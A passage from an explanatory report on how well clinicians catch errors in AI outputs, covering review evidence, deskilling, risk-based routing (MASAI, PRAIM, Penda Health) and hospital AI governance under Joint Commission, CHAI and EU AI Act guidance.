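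By this reasoning, the trials overstate how well reviewers perform in practice. But participants may also have been less careful than usual because no real patient was involved. Sánchez concludes from the 2023 mammography study that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but declines to infer how large the effect is in routine screening. That reading seems right for the other planted-error trials too.

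If reviewers do catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, the total after review in the last row of the table would be higher. With 100 errors and only 40% of them caught, it would be 159.

### What 140 studies measured

The largest recent survey of the field sounds much more positive than these trials. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) screened more than 17,000 records from January 2015 to October 2025 and included 140 studies. Of these, 121 (86%) reported favourable results for clinicians working with AI.

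Strong and colleagues warn against reading the 86% as an estimate of how well collaboration works. A study could count as favourable because clinicians were faster or liked the tool, and many studies took place under controlled conditions. Of the 140 studies, 88 dealt with diagnosis and only 11 with administrative work such as notes and billing codes, where the person's whole job is to check and sign the AI's output. They caution against assuming that results from diagnosis apply to such work, which can involve hidden checking and passive approval. Four of 26 studies of treatment decisions judged success by patient outcomes.

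Only 57 of the studies in the survey measured clinicians' trust in the AI, and 41 of those relied on asking clinicians, for instance about their confidence in the tool. Just six checked whether clinicians trusted the AI when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong, which is what a hospital needs to know about its reviewers. A questionnaire can reveal little about this, since the doctors who called the drafts trustworthy still missed two-thirds of the faulty ones.

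Another 2026 review, *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues), goes further than the evidence allows when it states that AI with a human in the loop outperforms both clinicians alone and AI alone. It is a narrative review with no pooled results and no standard way of extracting data, so a reader can't tell how many studies point the other way. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled results from more than a hundred studies of human and AI decisions in many fields. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better.

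Clinicians who use AI can outperform those who don't and still miss most of the AI's errors, because most of its outputs are right. Better performance in the 121 favourable studies therefore doesn't prove that human review is a safeguard against those errors.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill to check

Reviewers who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at the task it performs, and so become less able to notice its mistakes. Most of the direct evidence comes from one 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. Software can analyse the video during a colonoscopy and mark adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. After four centres in Poland introduced such software, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

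Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed these 1,443 unassisted examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were still about 31% lower.

The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors or patients to periods with or without exposure to AI. Patients who had an unassisted examination in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas. Something else, such as the season, might also have changed between the two periods. Three months is too short to show whether any loss is lasting, and the doctors may have tried less hard on days without the software, which would reflect effort more than skill. Strong and colleagues found that the studies in their survey rarely mentioned loss of skill and never tracked it systematically over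 time.

Even if the drop is real, a hospital might accept it. In a randomised trial, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, so patients could be better off overall as long as the software is always on. The drop matters when the software fails, and it matters for review because the reviewer is there to find what the software overlooks. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators become less prepared to take over as the machine does more.

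Sánchez proposes regular audits of how clinicians perform without AI, but acknowledges that nobody has validated them as a safety measure. Such audits would be fairly easy for colonoscopy, since clinics already track adenoma detection, but there is no comparable measure for doctors who sign drafted letters.

### The charge of false reassurance

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without saying what the human does, much as "greenwashing" makes a product look environmentally friendly. They build on Ben Green's 2022 argument that policies requiring human oversight assume, without good evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. According to Green, such policies may do harm because they let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid answering for the results.

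The reviewer can also end up taking the blame. Technology companies warned the UK National Commission about this "liability sink", and Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) use the same term in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, by analogy with the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer chip. Their project staged consultations about insulin and caesarean sections, with real clinicians, actors as patients and a mock AI tool. Both groups agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. A reviewer in the position of Biro's doctors would be liable for many errors they never noticed.

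The charge is convincing when nobody has measured the reviewer's effect, but it doesn't show that review is useless. In the first row of the table, review prevents 83 errors, and the mammography readers did reject some of the tool's false marks. Wilson and colleagues sensibly suggest asking what effect the human has and whether any work supports that claim. A hospital can answer if it knows its reviewers' catch rate and rate of wrong changes, but not if it knows only that a clinician signed every output.

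### What might help, and what it costs

Defenders of human review reply that the poor results come from bad working arrangements that hospitals can fix. Support for their proposals is uneven, and most of the proposals take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

The best direct evidence is for better interfaces, and it comes from the traffic light that Qazi and colleagues tested. Clinicians can read a coloured light quickly, but the hospital has to run three more models for every case, and a green light on a wrong answer could make reviewers less likely to catch it. Explanations are less dependable. Of the 53 studies Strong and colleagues found on explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 showed that explanations helped people understand the output or diagnose correctly, but 22 showed that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or making clinicians too trusting.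 In the Nottingham study, more marks on a mammogram also slowed readers down, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more.

Showing reviewers less AI output may help. In the keynote covered by *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar said that radiologists gained most from AI when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and that uncertain AI advice made them perform worse. He suggested showing them the AI's output only when they are unsure. That would save reading time, but it wouldn't help a radiologist who is confident and wrong.

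Committing to a judgment first should protect against bad advice, and the kidney trial fits this, since bad advice spoiled only one answer. But participants also rejected much of GPT-5's good advice, and the trial can't show how much of either result came from answering first. There is some evidence against working in strict sequence. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Handing over isn't quite the same as answering first, so the meta-analysis doesn't settle whether answering first helps.

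A full independent answer takes as long as doing the task without AI, so it is hard to justify for routine letters. The clinic's four buttons are much quicker, but participants in the kidney trial wrote out a diagnosis, and tapping a button may not work as well.

Limiting reviewers' workload could plausibly help them catch errors, but there is little direct proof that it does. A few studies in Strong and colleagues' survey linked over-reliance to time pressure, but the planted-error trials described here did not compare rushed reviewers with unhurried ones. At two minutes each, 10,000 outputs take 333 hours to review, which in the first row of the table is about four hours for each net reduction of one error. Cutting the time to 30 seconds per output would reduce this to one hour, but only if the reviewer still caught 60% of errors, which seems unlikely. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend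 rotating reviewers to protect their attention, which would mean training more of them.

Careful review may cancel out the benefit of AI-drafted messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 patient conversations at a rural health system. The researchers report that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. One easy way to reduce the load is to stop producing drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote one for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply. Those figures are from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may well write more usable drafts, but a draft for a message that needs no reply still wouldn't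 be worth reading.

Training probably helps novices most. Strong and colleagues report that studies with targeted training on the tool had better diagnostic results and more appropriate reliance, particularly among junior doctors. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, AI errors still misled doctors who had received 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost more than the 14 points these doctors lost, say 25.

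The last proposal is to insert test cases with known errors into the ordinary queue. If a clinic did this with one draft in 100, it would have 100 tests after 10,000 drafts, enough to estimate a 60% catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. At two minutes each, the tests would take a little over three hours to review, plus the time to write believable errors. The clinic would also need a dependable way to stop the test drafts from reaching patients. A second clinician would still have to check a sample of edited drafts, because planted errors don't measure how often reviewers make good drafts worse.

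Seeding is well suited to measuring how well reviewers catch errors. It might also keep them alert by making errors less rare, but the planted-error trials were one-off experiments that didn't test this over months of routine work. Reviewers could learn to recognise the planted errors, especially if the same person writes them all, and still miss real ones.

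## How cases are routed to people

Routing is the rule that decides which cases go to which person and which get no individual review. Giving every case the same review is also a routing choice. If a clinic's reviewers give each of 10,000 drafts two minutes, they spend most of their time on drafts that were already right, though that may be the best use of it.

The invented tool from earlier makes 300 errors in 10,000 outputs, and its reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs. Reviewing everything takes 333 hours and leaves 217 errors. If the tool also gives each output a risk score, and the riskiest 2,000 outputs contain 240 of the errors, reviewing only those takes 67 hours and leaves 174 errors. The 60 errors in the other 8,000 outputs get through, but the reviewer cannot introduce errors into the correct ones. If the score is useless, so that the 2,000 outputs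 contain only 60 errors, selective review leaves 283 errors.

### Six routing rules

| Rule | What happens to a case | Which errors get through |
|---|---|---|
| Review all | Every output waits for a person, who gives each one the same attention | Those the reviewer misses |
| Review above a risk score | The software scores each output. A person reviews those above a cut-off, and the rest take effect | Errors with low scores |
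| One reader or two | One person reads every case. A second person also reads those above a cut-off | Low-scoring errors that the only reader misses |
| Send uncertain cases to a person | The software settles the cases it is confident about, and a person decides the others | Confident errors |
| Alert on disagreement | The clinician decides first. The software interrupts only if it disagrees | Mistakes that both make, and alerts the clinician wrongly dismisses |
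| Random sample | A person checks, say, one output in 50, whatever its score | Nearly all errors outside the sample |

Hospitals can combine these rules. Random sampling protects few patients by itself, but it shows how many errors occur in low-scoring cases, which a hospital can't learn by reviewing only high-scoring ones.

The alert can go to a group instead of back to the same clinician. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which a high AI score sent a mammogram to a consensus meeting even if the radiologists had cleared it. This takes more staff time than a pop-up on one radiologist's screen, but no radiologist has to overturn their own decision alone.

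### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule is to review a case when p × d × H is greater than c. Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer notices the error, H is the harm avoided by fixing it, and c is the cost of the review. H and c must be in the same unit. For example, a review might cost £2 and fixing an error might avoid £500 of harm.

Suppose a review costs £2, a missed error costs £500, and the reviewer notices 60% of errors. If an output has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected saving from review is 0.02 × 0.6 × £500 = £6, which is more than the review costs, so the clinic should review the case. If the chance is 0.2%, the expected saving is only £0.60, and the clinic should skip the review. The break-even error rate is about 1 in 150. This rate is higher when errors do less harm, so a clinic shouldn't use the same cut-off for appointment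 reminders and drug doses.

The rule fails if the scores are miscalibrated, meaning that the predicted chance of an error doesn't match how often errors occur. Suppose the software gives every routine renewal a 0.2% chance of error, but the true chance is 2% for patients who have just left hospital, because their drug lists are out of date. The clinic skips all of those patients' renewals, although reviewing each one would be worth £6. Calibration could still look good on average across all patients. A score can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated, so a supplier's claim that high scores are riskier than low ones isn't enough to set a cut-off.

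The rule also fails when the reviewer rarely notices errors. At a 2% error rate, review by doctors who fix only a third of faulty drafts, as in Biro and colleagues' simulation, would still be worth £3.30 per case. If d falls to 15%, the value drops to £1.50, and under the rule the clinic would stop reviewing. But each unreviewed output still carries an expected £10 of harm, so the result does not justify releasing the outputs. The clinic needs a better reviewer or a better tool.

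The rule also leaves out the errors reviewers introduce. If they wrongly change 1% of correct outputs, and each wrong change is as harmful as an error by the software, that costs £4.90 per case. The value of the review then falls from £6 to £1.10, which is less than it costs. This is also why leaving 8,000 outputs unreviewed lowered the number of errors in the invented example.

### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

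The best evidence on routing comes from breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, although the great majority of women screened have no cancer and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), at four sites in Sweden, tested whether software could select the mammograms that need a second reader.

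Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, set out the procedure:

1. The software, Transpara, gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. Its makers calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations get each score.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
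3. The radiologists first read the images without the software's marks. They then turn the marks on, if there are any, since the software marks only examinations scoring 8 or more.
4. The software flags the riskiest 1%. Radiologists recall these women for more tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

When the software failed, as it did for 342 women, two radiologists read the images as usual. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read from the single-reader list.

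In earlier studies of the same software version, 87% to 90% of the cancers detected at screening were in the group with a score of 10. But that group contained only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one. The researchers therefore had good reason to keep one reader for the low scores.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results after follow-up.

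| Result | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

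In the MASAI trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings when AI routed the cases than when two radiologists read every case. The main aim was to show that this would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, just within that limit. The trial is therefore good evidence that this kind of routing is not much worse than using two readers for every case, but it doesn't prove that the routing prevents interval cancers.

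The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93, according to ecancer). Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial doesn't yet show how many fall into each category.

The extra detection probably didn't come from the routing either, because removing a second reader can't increase the number of cancers found. More likely causes are the marks on the images, the visible risk scores and the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. A hospital that copied only the cut-off would probably save time but might not find more cancers.

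One expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The radiologists' experience matters most for routing, because a less experienced radiologist reading alone would miss more of what a second reader used to catch.

### A "normal" label and a safety net: the PRAIM study

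Germany's screening programme also uses two readers, and the PRAIM study kept both for every woman (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software instead affected how closely the radiologists looked. It tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The cut-offs, based on past German screening data, were meant to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and apply the safety net to 1.5%. The rest got no label.

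The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, and recalled slightly fewer women. This is weaker evidence than MASAI's because radiologists chose, one examination at a time, whether to use the software. Some read the "normal" list with it and then switched to their old viewer for the harder cases, which forced the researchers to change their planned analysis. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 with the software and 6.0 without it, so the size of the increase depends heavily on whether the adjustment was right.

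In the AI group, the safety net flagged 3,959 examinations. Radiologists had initially read 2,233 of these as unsuspicious, which triggered the alert. They changed their minds in 1,077 cases, leading to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer.

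The "normal" label illustrates p × d × H with real numbers. Radiologists using the software found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or one in about 7,700. That rate combines p and d, because it counts only cancers that somebody noticed. At the average reading time of 39 seconds, each reader spent about 84 hours per cancer found. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women from this group, about 95 for each cancer found, and those recalls cause worry and further tests.

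Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, radiologists would have done 56.7% fewer readings and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But this calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 on an unlabelled one. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations in the AI group, compared with 0.23 in the control group. Less careful reading could explain this difference, but the comparison is based on 45 cancers in total and the groups weren't randomised. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, which would help show whether radiologists missed more cancers in the AI group.

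### Alerts that make a clinician look again: Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual roles by reviewing the clinician's work and determining when the clinician has to look at it again.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a key part, such as the diagnosis or the drugs. The model returns a colour and a reason. Green shows a tick, and yellow shows a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can still leave the plan unchanged.

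Penda set the boundaries between the colours by writing definitions and examples into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, trigger a red alert. At first, gaps in the patient's history did too, but this produced so many alerts that Penda relaxed the rule. Penda had considered running the check later, when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

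In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. The study covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better eight days later. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

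The alerts made little difference at first. Among clinicians who could see them, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as among clinicians whose alerts the software recorded but didn't show. Penda then coached its staff and told each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda also made the tool faster and more reliable in that period, so coaching may not explain the whole drop.

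The physicians' ratings also allow a check on the colours themselves:

| Final colour for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours put visits in the right order for diagnosis and treatment, but they didn't help with tests. A fifth of green diagnoses and a third of green treatment plans contained an error. The exact percentages are uncertain because pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but a clinic that didn't check green visits would miss many errors.

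*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit.

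In a review of 1,000 red alerts from the trial, an expert panel judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284. The alerts were generally warranted, but clinicians often didn't act on them properly. The trial added no incentives to use the tool.

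Clinicians shouldn't follow every alert. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier period in 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*).

Individual patients can still benefit in ways that a trial's average does not show. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credited the tool with helping her notice a baby's heart murmur she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

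### Algorithms that learn when to defer

In these three studies, people chose the cut-offs or wrote the severity rules. Machine-learning researchers have also tried to have an algorithm learn the routing, an approach called learned deferral. The training data include clinicians' past answers as well as the correct ones, so the algorithm can learn which cases it would get wrong but clinicians tend to get right, and pass those cases to clinicians. The appeal is that the routing takes account of the reviewer's abilities as well as the software's, but the method needs many past answers from similar clinicians and may go out of date when the staff or the model changes.

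PRAIM grew out of a simpler method called decision referral, which Leibig and colleagues tested on past mammograms. The AI decided the high-confidence cases and radiologists decided the rest, and the combination did better than either alone. In live screening, radiologists still read every mammogram, and the AI's high-confidence results became labels and alerts. With a general language model like the one at Penda, a clinic can write its routing rule in ordinary sentences. The rule is then easy to read and change, but someone still has to test whether the model applies it consistently.

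### What guidance says about thresholds, and who sets them

Some guidance, such as the World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop rule, leaves no room for a threshold. The European recommendation of two readers also applies regardless of a woman's risk. The MASAI trial did not follow that recommendation for about nine in ten women in its AI group.

Other texts, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and AMIA's proposal, tie the amount of oversight to risk but give no numerical cut-off. In *Balancing Innovation and Control*, Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025) accept that reviewing every output isn't always practical or necessary. They propose guidelines with tiers based on potential harm to patients, enforced through device certification, but don't define the boundaries between tiers. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel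 considers that MASAI's results confirm a role for AI-supported reading in screening. A screening programme that agrees still has to choose a cut-off that suits its own patients and staff. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines or a similar authority to define when AI may replace double reading.

AMIA is the clearest about who should make these choices, which its governance loop leaves to the hospital. The three studies differed in who made them. The MASAI researchers chose the score at which a second reader was needed, on a scale the manufacturer had calibrated. PRAIM's cut-offs seem to have come with the software. Penda's quality team set the colour boundaries and adjusted them after watching clinicians use the tool.

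Penda's arrangement seems the best model because much of the information needed to set the routing rule is local. A manufacturer may have the best data on how often its software is wrong, but it can't know how often a particular hospital's reviewers notice its errors, or how valuable an hour of their time is when some of them are on leave. Deciding how much harm to accept to save that time is a value judgement, and patients should have a say in it.

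The hospital also needs to know when an update changes the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score hardly changed. That update made the cut-off safer, but a different one could push cancers below it, even if the hospital's written policy of sending every score of 10 to two readers stayed the same.

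## Who approves a tool, who can stop it and who is responsible

A hospital that sets its own cut-offs needs people with the authority to do so. Usually the same people decide whether the hospital will use the tool, for which patients, on what evidence and with what human review. AMIA calls this the governance loop.

An approval is most useful when it is specific. For a sepsis score, a committee might approve its use on adults in general wards, but not on children or in intensive care. It might base the approval on a test against six months of the hospital's own records, require a nurse to see the patient within 15 minutes of an alert, and let the duty medical director switch the software off at any hour. If the committee leaves something out, staff will decide it themselves. For example, a ward manager might start using the score on teenagers if the approval doesn't set an age limit.

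### What the Joint Commission and CHAI ask of hospitals

The main US guidance on these decisions is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published by the Joint Commission and CHAI in September 2025. Its seven elements are policies and governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training. It covers clinical tools and administrative ones such as billing software. The Joint Commission and CHAI describe it as an initial, high-level document.

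Under the first element, a hospital sets up a formal governance structure and names at least one person with technical expertise, ideally in AI, to lead the work. The governance group needn't be a new team, and it could include executives, clinicians, staff from compliance, IT, patient safety and cybersecurity, and representatives of staff and patients. It writes the policies for choosing, introducing and using AI tools, and keeps the hospital's board informed about the tools' use and results. These reports could matter a good deal because the board can pay for more reviewers, which a committee often can't do.

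Before buying a tool, the hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool for the intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. Joint Commission and CHAI suggest collecting the answers on a model card, a standard summary of what a model does and where it is known to fail. Even with full answers, the hospital might not know how often its own doctors would catch the model's mistakes, because these questions are only about the model.

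They also suggest that contracts cover who has rights to the tool's outputs and to data on its local performance. Without such a clause, a hospital might need the vendor's permission to study its own reviewers' overrides.

None of the seven elements covers the review of individual outputs. The guidance warns that over-reliance could diminish human judgement, and mentions keeping humans in the decision-making process as one benefit of reporting safety events. It doesn't help a hospital decide which outputs need a signature, how long a reviewer should have, or what to do with an output nobody has reviewed. A hospital could follow all seven elements and still let a tool act without anyone approving individual cases.

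The guidance leaves this open, arguably with good reason, since no single rule would suit both a billing tool and software that reads brain scans. But each tool then needs its own rule, and the guidance doesn't specify who should write it.

### What the playbooks add

CHAI (2026) released a more detailed set of governance playbooks on 27 May 2026. More than 150 people took part in the workshops and working groups behind them. The playbooks set "baseline controls", which each hospital is supposed to interpret for its own circumstances. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation for health centres in New York, goes through the eight domains and suggests where to begin in each:

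| Domain | First steps for a hospital or clinic |
|---|---|
| AI policy | List the tools in use, name a policy owner and draft rules on acceptable use |
| Organisational structures | Appoint a lead, form a committee, and define intake, escalation and override paths |
| Organisational resources | Work out what staff, data and computing the work needs, and budget for them |
| Lifecycle management and use | Write a checklist for use before deployment, set monitoring alerts and decide what would justify retiring a tool |
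| Risk and impact assessments | Identify the high-risk uses, sort tools into risk tiers and check for bias in the local population |
| Data management and use | Find out what patient data the tools use and update agreements with vendors |
| Third-party management | List AI vendors, add AI terms to their contracts and review them every year |
| Education, training and feedback | Create training for each role and give staff a way to raise concerns |

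CHAI supplies a draft questionnaire for intake, when a department asks for a tool, so that the committee gets the same information about a scribe for the eye clinic as about a sepsis score. The committee can make all the decisions itself or let departments decide within shared rules. A central committee is more likely to notice that two departments are buying tools for the same job, but a department probably knows more about who will read the output and when.

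In CHAI's process, the hospital then tests the tool silently, running it on current patients without acting on its output. A small pilot follows, then wider use. The silent test can reveal that a model does badly on local patients, but staff don't use the output until the pilot, so that is the first chance to see whether they catch the errors. CHAI's list for the pilot stage includes real-world impact, usefulness and adoption. Adoption is a poor guide to the quality of review, because a doctor who accepts every output unread has fully adopted the tool.

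Human review counts toward an AI tool's risk tier. It is one of 11 "modifiers" in CHAI's risk tool for patient safety, each rated low, medium or high. Others include the consequences of failure, the patients' vulnerability, and the time available to intervene if the output is wrong. On the human-in-the-loop modifier, an AI tool is low risk if a relevant expert always reviews its output before any action, medium if that review is optional, and high if it never happens.

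This comes much closer to case-by-case review than the 2025 guidance did. But it still rates tools and doesn't forbid any, so a committee satisfied with the other ten modifiers could approve a tool that scores high on this one.

The larger problem is that the rating depends on whether an expert reviews the output, not on how well they review it. The drafting tool in Biro and colleagues' simulation would have scored low because a doctor reviewed every message, even though most of the faulty drafts got through. It would be better to treat a tool as medium until the hospital has measured what share of errors its reviewers catch, and only then consider the low score. The medium category has a similar weakness, since it wouldn't distinguish a tool whose optional review nearly everyone does from one whose review nearly everyone skips.

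CHAI's own example shows how easily the scoring can go wrong. A chatbot books outpatient appointments, and a person confirms each one "once scheduled". The tool should score high on this modifier if the chatbot has already taken the slot by then, because it acted before the review, and low if the booking is only provisional. A scoring mistake matters little here because a wrongly booked appointment is usually easy to fix. The same ambiguity matters more in a prescribing tool, because the patient might already have the drug when a person reviews the prescription.

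### A certificate for the hospital

The Joint Commission launched a certification based on this work in early June 2026, about a week after the playbooks came out. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification is open to US hospitals and health systems, including critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. The standards cover governance; data management; risk and bias reduction; monitoring and validation; and transparency, education and training.

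The programme certifies organisations and doesn't validate any AI product, so a hospital's AI tools may perform well or badly whether or not it is certified. A patient who sees the certificate learns that the hospital has a process for managing AI, but not whether anyone will check the software's reading of their scan.

Certifying the organisation still makes sense because the same sepsis score can be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another, depending on the threshold and who answers the alerts. Testing the product alone could not show this. However, an inspector might find good policies without ever seeing a reviewer at work. It would be useful to also ask each hospital for the measured catch rates of two review steps, one chosen by the hospital and one by the inspector.

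The certification is voluntary, so the first hospitals to apply will probably be those that already have strong governance. If certified hospitals later have fewer AI incidents, that won't prove the certificate was the reason.

### Who can stop a tool

A committee that meets once a month can approve a tool but is poorly suited to stopping one. Suppose an update is installed on a Friday evening and the sepsis score stops producing alerts. The nurse who notices at two in the morning needs to know whom to call, and that person needs the authority to act without waiting for the committee.

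CHAI tells hospitals to define escalation paths and decision rights, set criteria for retiring a tool, and negotiate exit clauses with vendors. Retiring a tool is slow and permanent, so hospitals also need a fast way to suspend one, sometimes only briefly. One sensible arrangement is to let several people suspend a tool but only the committee restart it. This would cause more needless suspensions, which is acceptable if the ward can go back to an older method, such as nurses scoring patients by hand. But if nobody has practised that method for two years, switching the tool off may be more dangerous than leaving it on.

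In the European Union, the duty to suspend will be a legal one. Article 26 of the AI Act covers deployers of high-risk systems. If a hospital has reason to think that a system may endanger health or safety even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay. The hospital must also:

- use the system according to the developer's instructions
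- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell affected staff and their representatives before using the system at work.

"Support" may be the most useful word in Article 26 for reviewers. A doctor with 30 seconds to review each note has competence, training and authority, but it is hard to argue that the hospital is supporting them. But the article sets no minimum time, so a regulator or court would have to decide how much is enough.

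Hospitals have a duty to follow the developer's instructions, which gives the developer a lot of influence over their obligations. If the instructions require a clinician to verify every fact in a drafted letter, a hospital that lets doctors skim it is in breach, even if doing so takes longer than writing the letter. Hospitals have good reason to read the instructions before signing a contract.

Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when certain listed systems help make decisions about them. The list includes software for emergency triage but not medical devices in general, so deployers would not have to tell most patients under this rule that AI reads their scans. Article 26 takes effect for medical devices on 2 August 2028, the same delayed date as Article 14.

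### Contracts and shared responsibility in the UK

The UK National Commission wants a shared-responsibility model that gives manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators distinct duties before anything goes wrong. HTN reports that contracts between a manufacturer and a provider should set out both parties' risk controls and regulatory commitments. The commission aims to prevent frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support.

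The commission's idea is easier to assess with an example. For the clinic that buys software to draft replies to patients, the contract might contain terms like these, which are invented:

| Risk | The manufacturer agrees to | The clinic agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| A draft gives an old dose | Link every dose to a dated entry in the record | Update drug lists within a day of a change |
| An update alters the drafts | Give 30 days' notice and share its test results | Repeat its own test before accepting the update |
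| Reviewers miss errors | Supply realistic drafts with known errors | Allow the agreed review time and measure the catch rate |
| The software becomes unsafe | Provide an off switch that works at any hour | Name the people who may use it and keep staff able to work without it |

Each promise in the table belongs to one party. This answers the most obvious objection to shared responsibility, that each party will assume another is dealing with the problem. It also helps the doctor, who can point to the contract if the clinic has promised two minutes per draft and staff are getting 30 seconds.

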